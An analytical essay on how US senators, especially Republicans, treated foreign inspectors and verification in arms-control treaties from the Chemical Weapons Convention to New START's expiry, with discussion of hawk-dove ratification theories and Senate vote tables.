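The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the business owner turned them away, but that an administrative warrant was enough. To get one, the government has to show that it chose the business under a reasonable general plan, whereas a criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe that a particular place contains evidence of a crime.

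Helms was therefore right about the ordinary rule, but his suggestion that the convention overrode it was weaker. A treaty ranks below the Constitution, as he told the UN Security Council three years later, and the convention allowed for constitutional limits on searches. Still, nothing in its text required American officials to get a warrant before leading foreign inspectors into an unwilling company, so critics had reason to want the point settled.

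The missile treaties had hardly raised the problem. The INF Treaty put Soviet inspectors outside the gates of only one defense contractor's plant, the Hercules plant in Utah, and the government had chosen that contractor in advance. The administration had said that under START I, any visit to a private firm without defense contracts would require the firm's consent.

Opponents also worried about trade secrets. A chemical company's most valuable knowledge may be a recipe, a catalyst or the temperature of a reaction, and a sample that an inspector took home could reveal it to a foreign competitor. Measuring missiles posed no such danger. This objection would have applied equally to an American inspector who sold what he learned, so it concerns property and secrecy more than sovereignty. Opponents often combined it with the sovereignty objection by stressing which countries the inspectors would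 come from.

### Industry and the Republican supporters

The companies with the most to lose from foreign inspectors mostly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1996 the heads of 53 large chemical companies warned that failure to ratify it could damage the industry's standing as a supplier. Many in the industry estimated that it would probably lose about $600 million a year in exports, out of some $60 billion. The convention restricted members' trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join. The United States had pushed for this penalty because it expected to be a member.

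Industry had also helped to write the inspection rules. According to material appended to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), most of the firms concerned had played a major role in the negotiations. Their support was self-interested, which makes it better evidence on trade secrets, because the same firms stood to lose both the secrets and the exports. Some businesses did object, and the hearing record on the Federation of American Scientists site includes letters of opposition from Sterling Chemicals and the Small Business Survival Committee.

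Republican supporters argued mainly on security grounds. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, and the treaty would oblige other countries to do the same. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the Gulf War, did not want to be associated with "those thugs" in Libya and North Korea who refused to join, according to the Congressional Record (1997). Bush, Gerald Ford and Colin Powell endorsed the treaty, and Bower credits Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana with quietly winning over undecided Republicans.

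One senator who supported the new convention even agreed with sovereigntists that inspections compromised sovereignty. According to the Congressional Record, the senator called the nuclear inspections that began under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty "an unheard of compromise of traditional sovereignty" and commended the convention for going further.

### The conditions

Biden asked opponents to list every objection they had. They came up with 33 conditions, and he and Helms agreed on 28 of them after more than 40 hours of meetings. The final text, from the U.S. Senate (1997), answers the complaints about inspectors in some detail:

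- If a company refuses a routine inspection, the American agency in charge must first obtain an administrative warrant. If anyone refuses a challenge inspection, it must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
- No sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- If an employee of the organization leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the organization must waive his immunity from lawsuits or otherwise satisfy the company. Failing that, Washington withholds half of its annual contribution.
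- Nothing in the convention requires any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States".

The first condition also partly addressed John Yoo's argument that foreign inspectors would be exercising American executive power. An American agency would have to obtain the warrant, so any legal compulsion would come from American officials.

Other conditions dealt with the organization itself. They capped American dues at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, required an independent office to audit the organization, and required the president to submit any amendment to the Senate. The resolution quoted Henry Cabot Lodge, who had fought the League of Nations almost eighty years earlier, on the Senate's right to attach reservations to treaties. These conditions are good evidence that some senators thought the organization needed restraining, a concern that bilateral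 missile treaties had not raised because they created no international agency.

The five remaining conditions would have kept the United States out of the convention until Russia and several hostile states joined, demanded changes to the articles on trade and assistance, required high confidence in verification, and barred inspectors from states such as Iran. Biden called them "killer conditions", and the Senate struck out all five. Only the last concerned foreign inspectors, and it was less radical than it sounds, because the convention already let members reject individual inspectors in advance. By the end, the two sides mostly disagreed about security, since negotiators had found wording to address most of the sovereignty objections.

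On April 24, 29 Republicans and all 45 Democrats voted for the treaty, and 26 Republicans voted against it. Ernest Hollings, the Democrat who had voted against both the INF Treaty and START I, voted yes.

Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, may have come closest to changing his mind. Helms named him as a sponsor of the five disputed conditions, including the one on inspectors' nationality. Lott lost the votes on all five but still voted for the treaty. However, the White House had made him other concessions, and Bower also reports that some Republicans feared the party would look as if it favored poison gas. Lott's vote shows that a leading conservative could accept foreign inspectors with safeguards, though he may never have objected to them on principle.

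### The right to refuse, and what it cost

The best-known exemption lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he decides may threaten national security. It comes from the law that carried out the convention, not from the Senate's conditions. Congress enacted that law in October 1998, after an earlier version had stalled.

While the earlier bill was before Congress, the arms control specialist Amy Smithson criticized this clause in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She pointed out that it contradicted the promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere, and predicted that other countries would copy it. The resolution that approved the treaty strengthened her point, because it required the president to seek a challenge inspection whenever he had persuasive information of a serious violation in another country,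 even though the clause let the United States refuse such inspections itself.

The ban on sending samples abroad did less damage in ordinary cases, because inspectors carry their own analytical equipment and rarely need an outside laboratory. It matters most in disputed cases, when independent analysis could show whether a country has cheated. If the inspected country can insist on a laboratory on its own territory, other countries have less reason to trust the result.

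The warrant requirement was the easiest to reconcile with the treaty, which had left room for constitutional limits, but it could still delay or block a challenge inspection. A foreign government might suspect an American plant because of secret intelligence that it would not show to an American judge, and without that evidence the judge might not find probable cause.

It is hard to say how much these exemptions have weakened verification in practice. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter century, so nobody tested the president's right to refuse one. Governments had other reasons not to request one, such as the embarrassment of accusing another member and finding nothing. Routine inspectors made more than 85 visits in 20 countries in the first six months, though American companies had to wait for the 1998 law to make their declarations.

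Smithson also noted that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had accepted the convention's inspection rules. In 1987 the agencies had pressed Reagan to limit Soviet access. This time members of Congress wanted tighter limits than the agencies did, which suggests that they were concerned about more than secrecy.

### The test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also provided for an international organization, with a worldwide network of sensors and a right to on-site inspections. The Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on October 13, 1999. Bower says the main stated objections were doubts that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without tests, that the treaty could be verified, and that it would stop other countries from building weapons. He also thinks many conservatives wanted to punish Clinton after failing to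 remove him from office in the impeachment trial that February. Kyl had quietly lined up votes against the treaty since the spring. Lugar, who had done much for the chemical convention, voted no.

Patrick treats the treaty's defeat as an effort to keep freedom of action, which is sovereignty in the sense of freedom to set policy. Foreign inspectors had little to do with the outcome. Critics complained that inspections would be too hard to obtain, because 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council had to approve each one. Hawks objected to the international agency in this case because it might stop Americans from inspecting other countries. The treaty also had no industry backing it comparable to the chemical manufacturers.

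### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add them. The draft would have created another international organization, required governments to declare important biological facilities, and allowed inspectors to visit some of them at random and investigate suspected violations.

In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration told the other negotiators in Geneva that it could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. Donald Mahley, the American ambassador to the talks, argued mainly that the protocol would not make it much easier to catch cheats and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The first argument had some merit, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous germ and quickly destroy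 the evidence. The second resembled the trade-secret argument made against the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but American drug companies, unlike chemical companies, strongly opposed routine visits, and they would not lose an export market if the protocol failed.

Mahley's stated reasons were about effectiveness and secrecy. The administration's alternative, that each country pass and enforce its own criminal laws against biological weapons, was closer to sovereigntism. The president rejected the protocol himself, so the Senate never voted on it, and nobody knows how many Republicans would have accepted it.

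### The IAEA Additional Protocol, 2004

The same administration supported international inspectors for nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had missed Iraq's secret program before 1991. In response, it drew up the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt the protocol declare much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the makers of enrichment equipment, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice.

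As a recognized nuclear power, the United States did not have to accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol. It signed its own version in 1998 mainly to persuade other countries to accept theirs, since some complained that inspections put their companies at a disadvantage. A national security exclusion lets the United States keep the agency away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from associated places and information, and the United States alone decides what qualifies. President George W. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in 2002 and urged its approval in a speech in February 2004. The Senate consented on March 31 without a roll-call vote, and the protocol took effect in 2009.

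This exclusion goes at least as far as the president's right to refuse a chemical inspection, but it did much less harm to verification because the agency had openly agreed to it and it applied to a country that everyone knew had nuclear weapons. Giving the same exclusion to a country that has promised not to build such weapons would defeat the purpose of the protocol.

### Which features drew sovereignty language?

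The table compares these agreements with the earlier ones on four features. "Clear gain" means the United States plainly obtained more than it gave up.

| Agreement | Private premises | International agency | Many parties | Clear gain for the United States | Sovereignty objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | One plant, from outside the gate | No | No | Yes | Very few |
| START I | One plant, and others by consent | No | Five, after the Soviet breakup | Partly | Very few |
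| Open Skies | From the air | A commission, but no inspectors of its own | Yes | Small | Very few in 1993 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, including undeclared sites | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Many |
| Test ban | Possible, but rarely likely | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Some, about freedom to test |
| Biological protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, in the Bush administration's view | Few; mostly secrecy and business |
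| Additional Protocol | Yes, with an exclusion | Yes | No; an agreement with the agency | Yes, in other countries' compliance | Few |

Constitutional objections arose when a treaty gave inspectors the right to enter private companies that had never worked for the military and might not want them there. Most AI companies would also fit that description. The involvement of an international agency prompted complaints about UN bureaucrats and led the Senate to impose conditions on budgets and audits. The number of countries in a treaty made little difference by itself, since more than 20 belonged to Open Skies and no senator opposed it. Opponents who doubted that a treaty benefited the United States usually talked about Russia, Iran and cheating. Those doubts still made the sovereignty complaints more persuasive, because few people will accept an intrusion that brings nothing in return.

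The Additional Protocol also involved an international agency and access to private premises, yet it passed quietly, so those features alone don't explain the objections to other treaties. Its national security exclusion is one likely reason, but a Republican president was also asking for the protocol, whereas Clinton had asked for the chemical convention and the test ban. Helms had also retired by then.

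Helms provides the best evidence that a treaty's design affected the arguments. He voted against both the INF Treaty and the chemical convention, but he raised foreign inspectors as a threat to Americans only against the second. The missile treaties gave Americans a matching right to inspect Soviet bases. Under the chemical convention, an Iranian working for the organization might enter a plant in Delaware, but the American government would gain no right to send its own officers to Iran. Iran was not a more dangerous enemy than the Soviet Union, so danger cannot explain why he minded Iranians more than Soviet officers.

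## Why did later Republicans turn away from verified nuclear treaties?

In March 2003 the Senate unanimously approved a nuclear treaty with Russia that provided for no inspections. When it approved another in December 2010 that brought inspectors back, two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it. This was partly because a Republican president had asked for the first treaty and a Democrat for the second. Republicans also wanted new weapons, missile defenses and, later, limits on China. Russian violations strengthened the position of former officials who had long thought arms control a mistake.

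### The Moscow Treaty

George W. Bush wanted fewer treaty limits on American forces. In December 2001 he announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He argued mainly that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* points out that he did not ask the Senate to approve the withdrawal. Bush objected to losing the freedom to set policy, an objection that would have applied even if Russia had kept every rule.

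George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on May 24, 2002. The three-page treaty required each country to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Neither country had to destroy any warheads or follow a schedule. Russia had sought detailed limits and counting rules, but the Congressional Research Service (2005) found that the United States had kept its freedom to set its own force levels and had avoided limits on stored warheads and missile defenses. In a July 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the administration argued that nobody should miss the Soviet era, when teams of lawyers drafted hundreds of pages of treaty text.

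In the hearings that summer, senators of both parties asked why the treaty had no verification measures. *Senate Reviews U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reductions Treaty* (Boese, 2002) reports that officials largely played down the concern. On the Senate floor, Democrats proposed annual intelligence reports on Russian compliance and a larger role for the Senate in any withdrawal. The proposals failed 50 to 45 and 50 to 44, according to the Acronym Institute, in votes that CBS News described as largely partisan. Republicans mostly voted against the compliance reports, though they had demanded stricter verification throughout the 1980s.

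The Senate then approved the treaty 95 to 0. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate ever considered", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons*, but he voted for it. The U.S. Senate roll call shows that Ernest Hollings and Larry Craig, who had both opposed START I despite its inspections, also voted for it.

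Supporters of the Moscow Treaty could partly answer concerns about verification, because START I's inspections would continue until 2009, three years before the new treaty's deadline. But those inspections checked only maximum warhead loads, while the Moscow Treaty limited the warheads actually deployed.

No senator voted against the treaty, but The New American, the magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, raised a sovereignty objection. It marked down every senator who voted yes because it considered the treaty a step in a UN disarmament process. The treaty gave the UN no role and admitted no inspectors, so a few people on the right evidently did object to any arms agreement on sovereignty grounds.

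### New START

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. START I had expired four months earlier, and neither country had inspectors in the other.

| | Moscow Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | No limit | 700 |
| Inspections a year | None | 18 |
| Senate vote | 95–0 | 71–26 |
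| Republicans against | None | 26 of the 39 who voted |

Ten of the 18 inspections were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried. The other eight were for sites with weapons in storage or awaiting destruction.

Most Republican senators deferred to Jon Kyl on New START. Kyl complained that the treaty's verification was inadequate, asked to see the negotiating record and doubted that the Senate had time to consider the treaty before the new Congress met. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said that Russia cheated on every arms control treaty. Both men had earlier voted for the Moscow Treaty, which added no verification measures, and Kyl had praised its simplicity.

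Partisanship only partly explains why later Republicans changed their minds. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the START I inspections that had made the Moscow Treaty tolerable had ended. Those were good reasons to want strong verification, but rejecting New START would have left the United States with no inspections.

Edwin Feulner, the president of the Heritage Foundation, argued that the treaty would certainly reduce American forces but not necessarily Russian ones, and would leave Russia with ten times as many short-range nuclear weapons. Critics also feared that it would restrict missile defense, because its preamble mentioned a link between offensive and defensive weapons. Mitt Romney, a likely presidential candidate, came close to arguing from sovereignty when he warned that a joint American and Russian commission would have wide latitude to amend the treaty. But the commission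 could act only if both governments agreed, so Moscow could not use it to impose anything.

Kyl mainly wanted a firm commitment of money to modernize American nuclear forces. The Obama administration responded with a ten-year plan for the laboratories and plants that maintain warheads. The administration first proposed about $80 billion, then raised this to roughly $85 billion in November 2010. Kyl still voted against the treaty, but the offer may have helped persuade other senators, including both from Tennessee, where the plan included a new uranium plant. Henry Jackson had made a similar bargain over the 1963 test ban.

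New START needed only seven Republican votes and got 13. George H. W. Bush endorsed it, as did all six living former Republican secretaries of state, including George Shultz, who had presented the INF Treaty to the Senate in 1988. Shultz and four of the others argued that without New START the United States could not inspect Russian forces, which is still the basic Republican case for verified limits.

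The American Conservative's *Conservatives and Treaties* argued that such endorsements no longer carried most of the party because the older Republican internationalists were leaving politics by 2010, and senators were treating hard-liners such as John Bolton and Richard Perle as authorities. These officials had opposed arms control under earlier Republican presidents, who overruled them. This explanation fits the votes better than the theory that conservatives oppose all treaties, which the Moscow Treaty contradicts. But simple opposition to Obama would have produced the same result, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

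### Russia's missile and the end of the INF Treaty

In 2014 the Obama administration found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly as far as 500 kilometers, the shortest range the treaty banned. In November 2018 Dan Coats, Donald Trump's director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised its tests. It fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia developed a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

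The right to inspect had ended in 2001, but inspectors would probably not have caught the 9M729 even if inspections had continued. They could visit only listed sites connected with the old missiles, and Novator, which developed the new missile, was not the company they had monitored at Votkinsk. An inspector who did find a 9M729 could not have determined its range by measuring the missile. A treaty with updated site lists and test data might have helped. As at Krasnoyarsk, American intelligence found the violation without inspectors.

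Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, and the United States formally withdrew on August 2, 2019. The main reason he gave was Russian cheating, but his administration also argued that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied the United States. Russia could have resolved the first objection by scrapping its 9M729 missile, but the second applied to any treaty that left China out.

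### New START runs out

Trump told Putin in 2017 that New START was one of Obama's bad deals, and in 2020 his officials tried to bring China into a successor treaty, but China refused. Joe Biden then extended New START for five years, days before it was due to expire.

By then inspections had stopped, for reasons unrelated to American objections about sovereignty. The two countries suspended visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and said Russia could not admit American inspectors, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. Washington revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June.

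In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea good but had not formally replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of an agency report. For the first time in more than 50 years, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an arrangement that ignored China's buildup would make the United States and its allies less safe. China had more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States had roughly 4,000 each. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told a Geneva conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense, according to Mondo's *SAD poziva na novi nuklearni sporazum* (2026).

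American officials met Russian and then Chinese representatives in Geneva later that month. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held a three-way summit in Shenzhen and issued a short declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. The three leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated a 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration contains no limits, inspections or timetable. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, as Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported.

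China gave a small sign of movement. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which suggests they had not dropped the idea. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) considers advance notice of missile launches one of the more feasible next steps. It also suggests that China might voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since China is unlikely to exceed it. Neither step would need foreign inspectors.

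The declaration also addressed sovereignty, though not in connection with weapons. Trump joined the presidents of America's two main rivals in stressing the principle of state consent and saying that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. This fits the view that sovereigntists object more to international bodies than to agreements between states, but it is weak evidence because the declaration was not binding.

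### The case against arms control as such

The fullest current statement of the conservative case comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank whose contributors include former Republican defense officials. Its scholars argue that weapons follow from political aims, so a hostile government will not give up weapons it needs, and governments reduce their forces anyway once hostility fades. Michaela Dodge, who wrote the institute's August 2026 study, quotes the strategist Colin Gray's conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". She made the argument at a September 2025 symposium, which the institute published as *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026).

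In the study itself, Dodge adds that American restraint does not lead adversaries to show restraint. After the Cold War, she argues, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and delayed new ones, while China used its new wealth for a nuclear buildup. This is a reasonable argument against unilateral restraint, but it is weaker against a treaty that requires both sides to act and lets each check the other.

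Robert Joseph, George W. Bush's top arms control official, recalled at the symposium that in 1987 the Soviets asked to saw a few inches off some SS-20 launchers and keep them for farm work. The chief American negotiator agreed at once, and by Joseph's account the launchers later went to a nuclear-armed ally. Susan Koch, a former Pentagon and White House official, described cheating by Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea, and of these four cases only Krasnoyarsk ended well. Her cases show how hard it is to enforce an agreement, but not how often states comply, because she chose them for their violations.

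START I fits Gray's formula poorly. Relations with Moscow had improved by 1992, so on his account the treaty should have been unimportant, but it helped rid three former Soviet republics of nuclear weapons.

These authors hardly discuss foreign inspectors in the United States. Dodge opens with a 1994 complaint by Republican senator Strom Thurmond that Americans had turned arms control agreements into "a kind of holy writ". But she expects the United States to keep negotiating and recommends a "Red Team" of officials to challenge the government's assumptions. David Trachtenberg, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, went further at the symposium and suggested thanking arms control agreements for their service and sending them on their way.

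Trump does not share that view. In Shenzhen he talked about reducing all three arsenals. He also told Fox News that a country needs "only about ten" nuclear weapons, though he admitted deep cuts would be hard for him.

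## Was it the hawkish president, the security argument or the treaty design?

Republicans may have voted for the INF Treaty and START I because they trusted the presidents who signed them, because the treaties made the country safer, or because the inspections lacked the features that sovereigntists dislike. Since the 1980s, a Republican president's signature has been the best predictor of Republican votes for a treaty. Treaty design probably helps to explain the main exception, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which split the party. But the Senate has voted on few such treaties, and in 1988 and 1992 all three explanations predicted Republican support.

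### The Nixon-to-China theory

Richard Nixon made his name as an anti-communist, so his 1972 visit to communist China surprised the world. Americans concluded that only a hawk could have made the trip, because nobody could accuse him of being soft on communism.

*When does it take a Nixon to go to China?*, by the economists Cukierman and Tommasi, treats this as a problem of information. A president has expert advisers and secret intelligence, so he knows more than voters do about whether a policy will work. He can't simply tell them, because they are unsure of his ideology, and a president who wanted a deal for its own sake would give the same assurances. Voters therefore judge a policy partly by who proposes it. The version published in 1998 identifies conditions under which a governing party improves its electoral prospects by proposing something out of character. Its examples include Nixon,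 Israel's Menachem Begin, and populist parties that brought in free-market reforms.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose voters think a treaty is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that a dove, who favors conciliation, would endorse 95 percent of good treaties and 80 percent of bad ones, while a hawk would endorse 80 percent of good treaties and only 10 percent of bad ones. Of 100 good treaties and 100 bad ones, the dove would endorse 95 good ones and 80 bad ones. A treaty he endorses therefore has a 95 in 175 chance of being good, or about 54 percent, barely above the original 50 percent. The hawk would endorse 80 good treaties and 10 bad ones, so his endorsement raises the chance to 80 in 90, or about 89 percent.

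The size of the hawk's advantage depends on what voters believed beforehand.

| Voters' belief that the treaty is good | After a dove endorses it | After a hawk endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 67% |
| 50% | 54% | 89% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

The gap between hawk and dove is 44 points when voters start out suspicious, but only 14 points when they start out fairly confident. Someone who had come to trust Mikhail Gorbachev by 1988 needed Reagan's reassurance less than someone who still expected Gorbachev to cheat. The hawk's advantage would disappear if voters thought he endorsed whatever his own administration negotiated.

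The theory works best for facts that voters cannot check, such as whether Moscow will comply, and less well for sovereignty. Everyone who followed the debate in 1988 knew that Soviet inspectors were going to live in Utah, and they learned nothing new about that from Reagan's signature. A sovereigntist might still have trusted that Reagan also disliked foreign officials and had accepted them only for a good reason. But this would be trust in Reagan's values, which is slightly different from trust in his knowledge.

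### What a dove has to pay

Democrats have also won approval for arms treaties, so being a dove evidently doesn't rule it out. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dove can get the same result but has to concede more. They write that Hubert Humphrey could have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, "but his ticket would have been more expensive."

Their model begins with the share of its resources that each country spends on its military, which they call m. A politician's satisfaction with his own country's spending is:

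(1 − m<sub>own</sub>) + g × m<sub>own</sub> / (m<sub>own</sub> + m<sub>rival</sub>)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over, multiplied by g, the value the politician places on it, which is higher for hawks.

For example, suppose both countries spend 20 percent. A politician with a g of 1.25 would like his country to spend 30 percent, while one with a g of 0.45 would like it to spend 10 percent, even if the rival cuts nothing. (The ideal level is the square root of g × m<sub>rival</sub>, minus m<sub>rival</sub>.) The second politician might therefore sign a treaty that he expected the other side to break. Other senators know this, so his signature does not reassure them.

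A moderately hawkish president does not have this problem, because he would make the cuts only if he expected the adversary to comply. An extreme hawk signs no agreement, because he rejects even the smallest cuts that the adversary would accept.

A dovish president needs the endorsement of a senator who specializes in defense and knows as much about the adversary as the president does. Such senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they may want smaller arms cuts or something in return for their support. Usually they get more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover. A favor unrelated to defense would look improper and would not make the treaty seem safer.

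In the model, an endorsement can be persuasive even if the endorser received something in return. He demands more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and his colleagues can see how much he received. A modest demand is therefore evidence that he thinks the treaty is safe.

Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of agreements, starting with SALT I and SALT II. Nixon made concessions to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972, including money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway." Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but thought they had "nowhere else to go." The Senate approved each of the two SALT I agreements 88 to 2.

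Jimmy Carter had a harder time finding an endorser for SALT II. After failing to win over Henry Jackson and Howard Baker, his officials turned to Sam Nunn, who had a reputation for defense expertise. Nunn and two colleagues asked for the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent in real terms, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted in July 1979 but announced an increase of about 4 percent on December 12, less than two weeks before Soviet troops began moving into Afghanistan. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book about the debate, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August.

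The other pair is the Moscow Treaty and New START. To win ratification, George W. Bush conceded almost nothing, while Barack Obama promised billions of dollars for nuclear modernization. Senator Jeff Sessions, a Republican from Alabama, argued in 2010 that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively. His argument closely resembles the distrust of doves that the model describes.

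But the cases in each pair differed in ways that gave senators reasons for caution besides the president's reputation. Relations with Moscow were much better in 1972 than in 1979, and Russia invaded Georgia between the votes on the Moscow Treaty and New START. Three of the four agreements also had no inspection provisions of their own, so the comparison offers little evidence about whether a hawk can persuade his party to accept foreign officials on American soil.

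Hawkishness and partisan hostility also have the same effect in the model, so a Republican who voted against New START because he distrusted Obama's judgment on Russia would be indistinguishable from one who wanted to deny Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues do predict that growing polarization will force Democratic presidents to make larger concessions, reduce the cuts they can achieve and tempt them to use executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

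### What the experiments leave out

Researchers can use experiments to show people the same policy under different leaders, which they cannot do with historical cases. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran survey experiments because earlier evidence on the Nixon-to-China theory was mixed. They found that hawks are better placed than doves to start reconciliation with a foreign enemy without losing support at home.

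This result supports the hawkish-president explanation, but starting a reconciliation is a broader and vaguer step than admitting an enemy's inspectors to a factory. Ordinary voters may also matter less to an arms treaty than senators do. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey, taken shortly before the New START vote, in which 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

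None of this research on hawks and doves isolates the effect of concerns about sovereignty. The experiments test reactions to the leader who makes the offer, not to the inspectors the country would have to accept. A direct test would describe the same basic treaty to everyone but randomly vary four details: the president's party, whether the inspectors work for the rival government or an international agency, whether they enter a military base or a private company, and whether Americans get the same access in return. It would also need to tell people that the chance of catching a cheater was the same in every version. Otherwise, people might reject the international agency only because they thought it less competent.

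### Why Reagan's partner was a dove

If hawks make the best peacemakers, Gorbachev's role needs explaining. He was a dove and behaved like one, yet he did as much as the hawkish Reagan to improve relations, and perhaps more. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (International Security, 2025) that earlier research overlooked this because it concentrated on leaders who face elections.

His answer is that an elected leader has to persuade the public that a deal is wise, and a hawk's credibility helps him greatly in doing so. A dictator has much less need to persuade the public, so a dovish one can act on his wish for agreement. The most promising pair is therefore a hawk who leads a democracy and a dove who leads an autocracy. Each also has reason to prefer the other, because the hawk can deliver his country's support and the dove wants a deal.

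Goldfien finds several signs of this in the 1980s. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy had fallen as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he began to negotiate seriously. Nixon visited Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish successor. Gorbachev replaced his hard-line foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and was pragmatic about old obstacles such as inspections at nuclear sites. By December 1987, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favorably as unfavorably, which must have made it easier for senators to vote for a treaty with him.

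Nixon's advice is valuable evidence because he gave it before anyone knew how the negotiations would end. Gorbachev's statement that Reagan's most important quality was having "the trust of the American people" is weaker evidence, because it comes from a tribute he wrote after Reagan died in 2004, when he had every reason to be generous.

The second case is the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Begin, an elected hardliner, agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. According to an account Goldfien quotes, many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin had accepted such concessions, "there must be no other choice." This reasoning is almost exactly what the theory of the hawk's advantage describes. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, ruled as a dictator and continued the talks even as his foreign ministers resigned.

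Autocratic doves may have less freedom than this suggests. Gorbachev depended on other senior officials, and hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991, less than three weeks after he signed START I. Their main aim, though, was to hold the Soviet Union together. Goldfien accepts that such officials can constrain a dictator, but argues that they know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves, so a hawk would be no better placed than a dove to persuade them.

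A more serious limitation is that both cases ended in agreement and both paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. Without failures and other pairings to compare them with, the cases cannot show how much that combination raised the chance of success. For this reason, Goldfien recommends that researchers examine all international rivalries.

He also acknowledges that Soviet power had declined a great deal by the end of the Cold War. Rivals can evidently reconcile without one of them collapsing, since Egypt and Israel were becoming more evenly matched before they made peace. But Soviet decline could still have been the main cause of reconciliation in the Soviet case.

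### What the Senate votes favor

The table compares eight treaties that the Senate voted on. It lists the president who signed each treaty separately from the one in office at the vote, because three of George H. W. Bush's treaties came to a vote under Bill Clinton. Most of the Republican percentages come from Kreps and colleagues, whose table wrongly dates the START I vote to 1994.

| Treaty | Signed by | In office at the vote | Parties | Private premises | Who inspects | Republican support |
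|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Republican | Republican | 2 | One plant, from outside the gate | The other party | 91% |
| START I | Republican | Republican | 5 | One plant, and others by consent | The other parties | 88% |
| Open Skies | Republican | Democrat | More than 20 | From the air | Other members | No opposition |
| START II | Republican | Democrat | 2 | As in START I | The other party | 91% |
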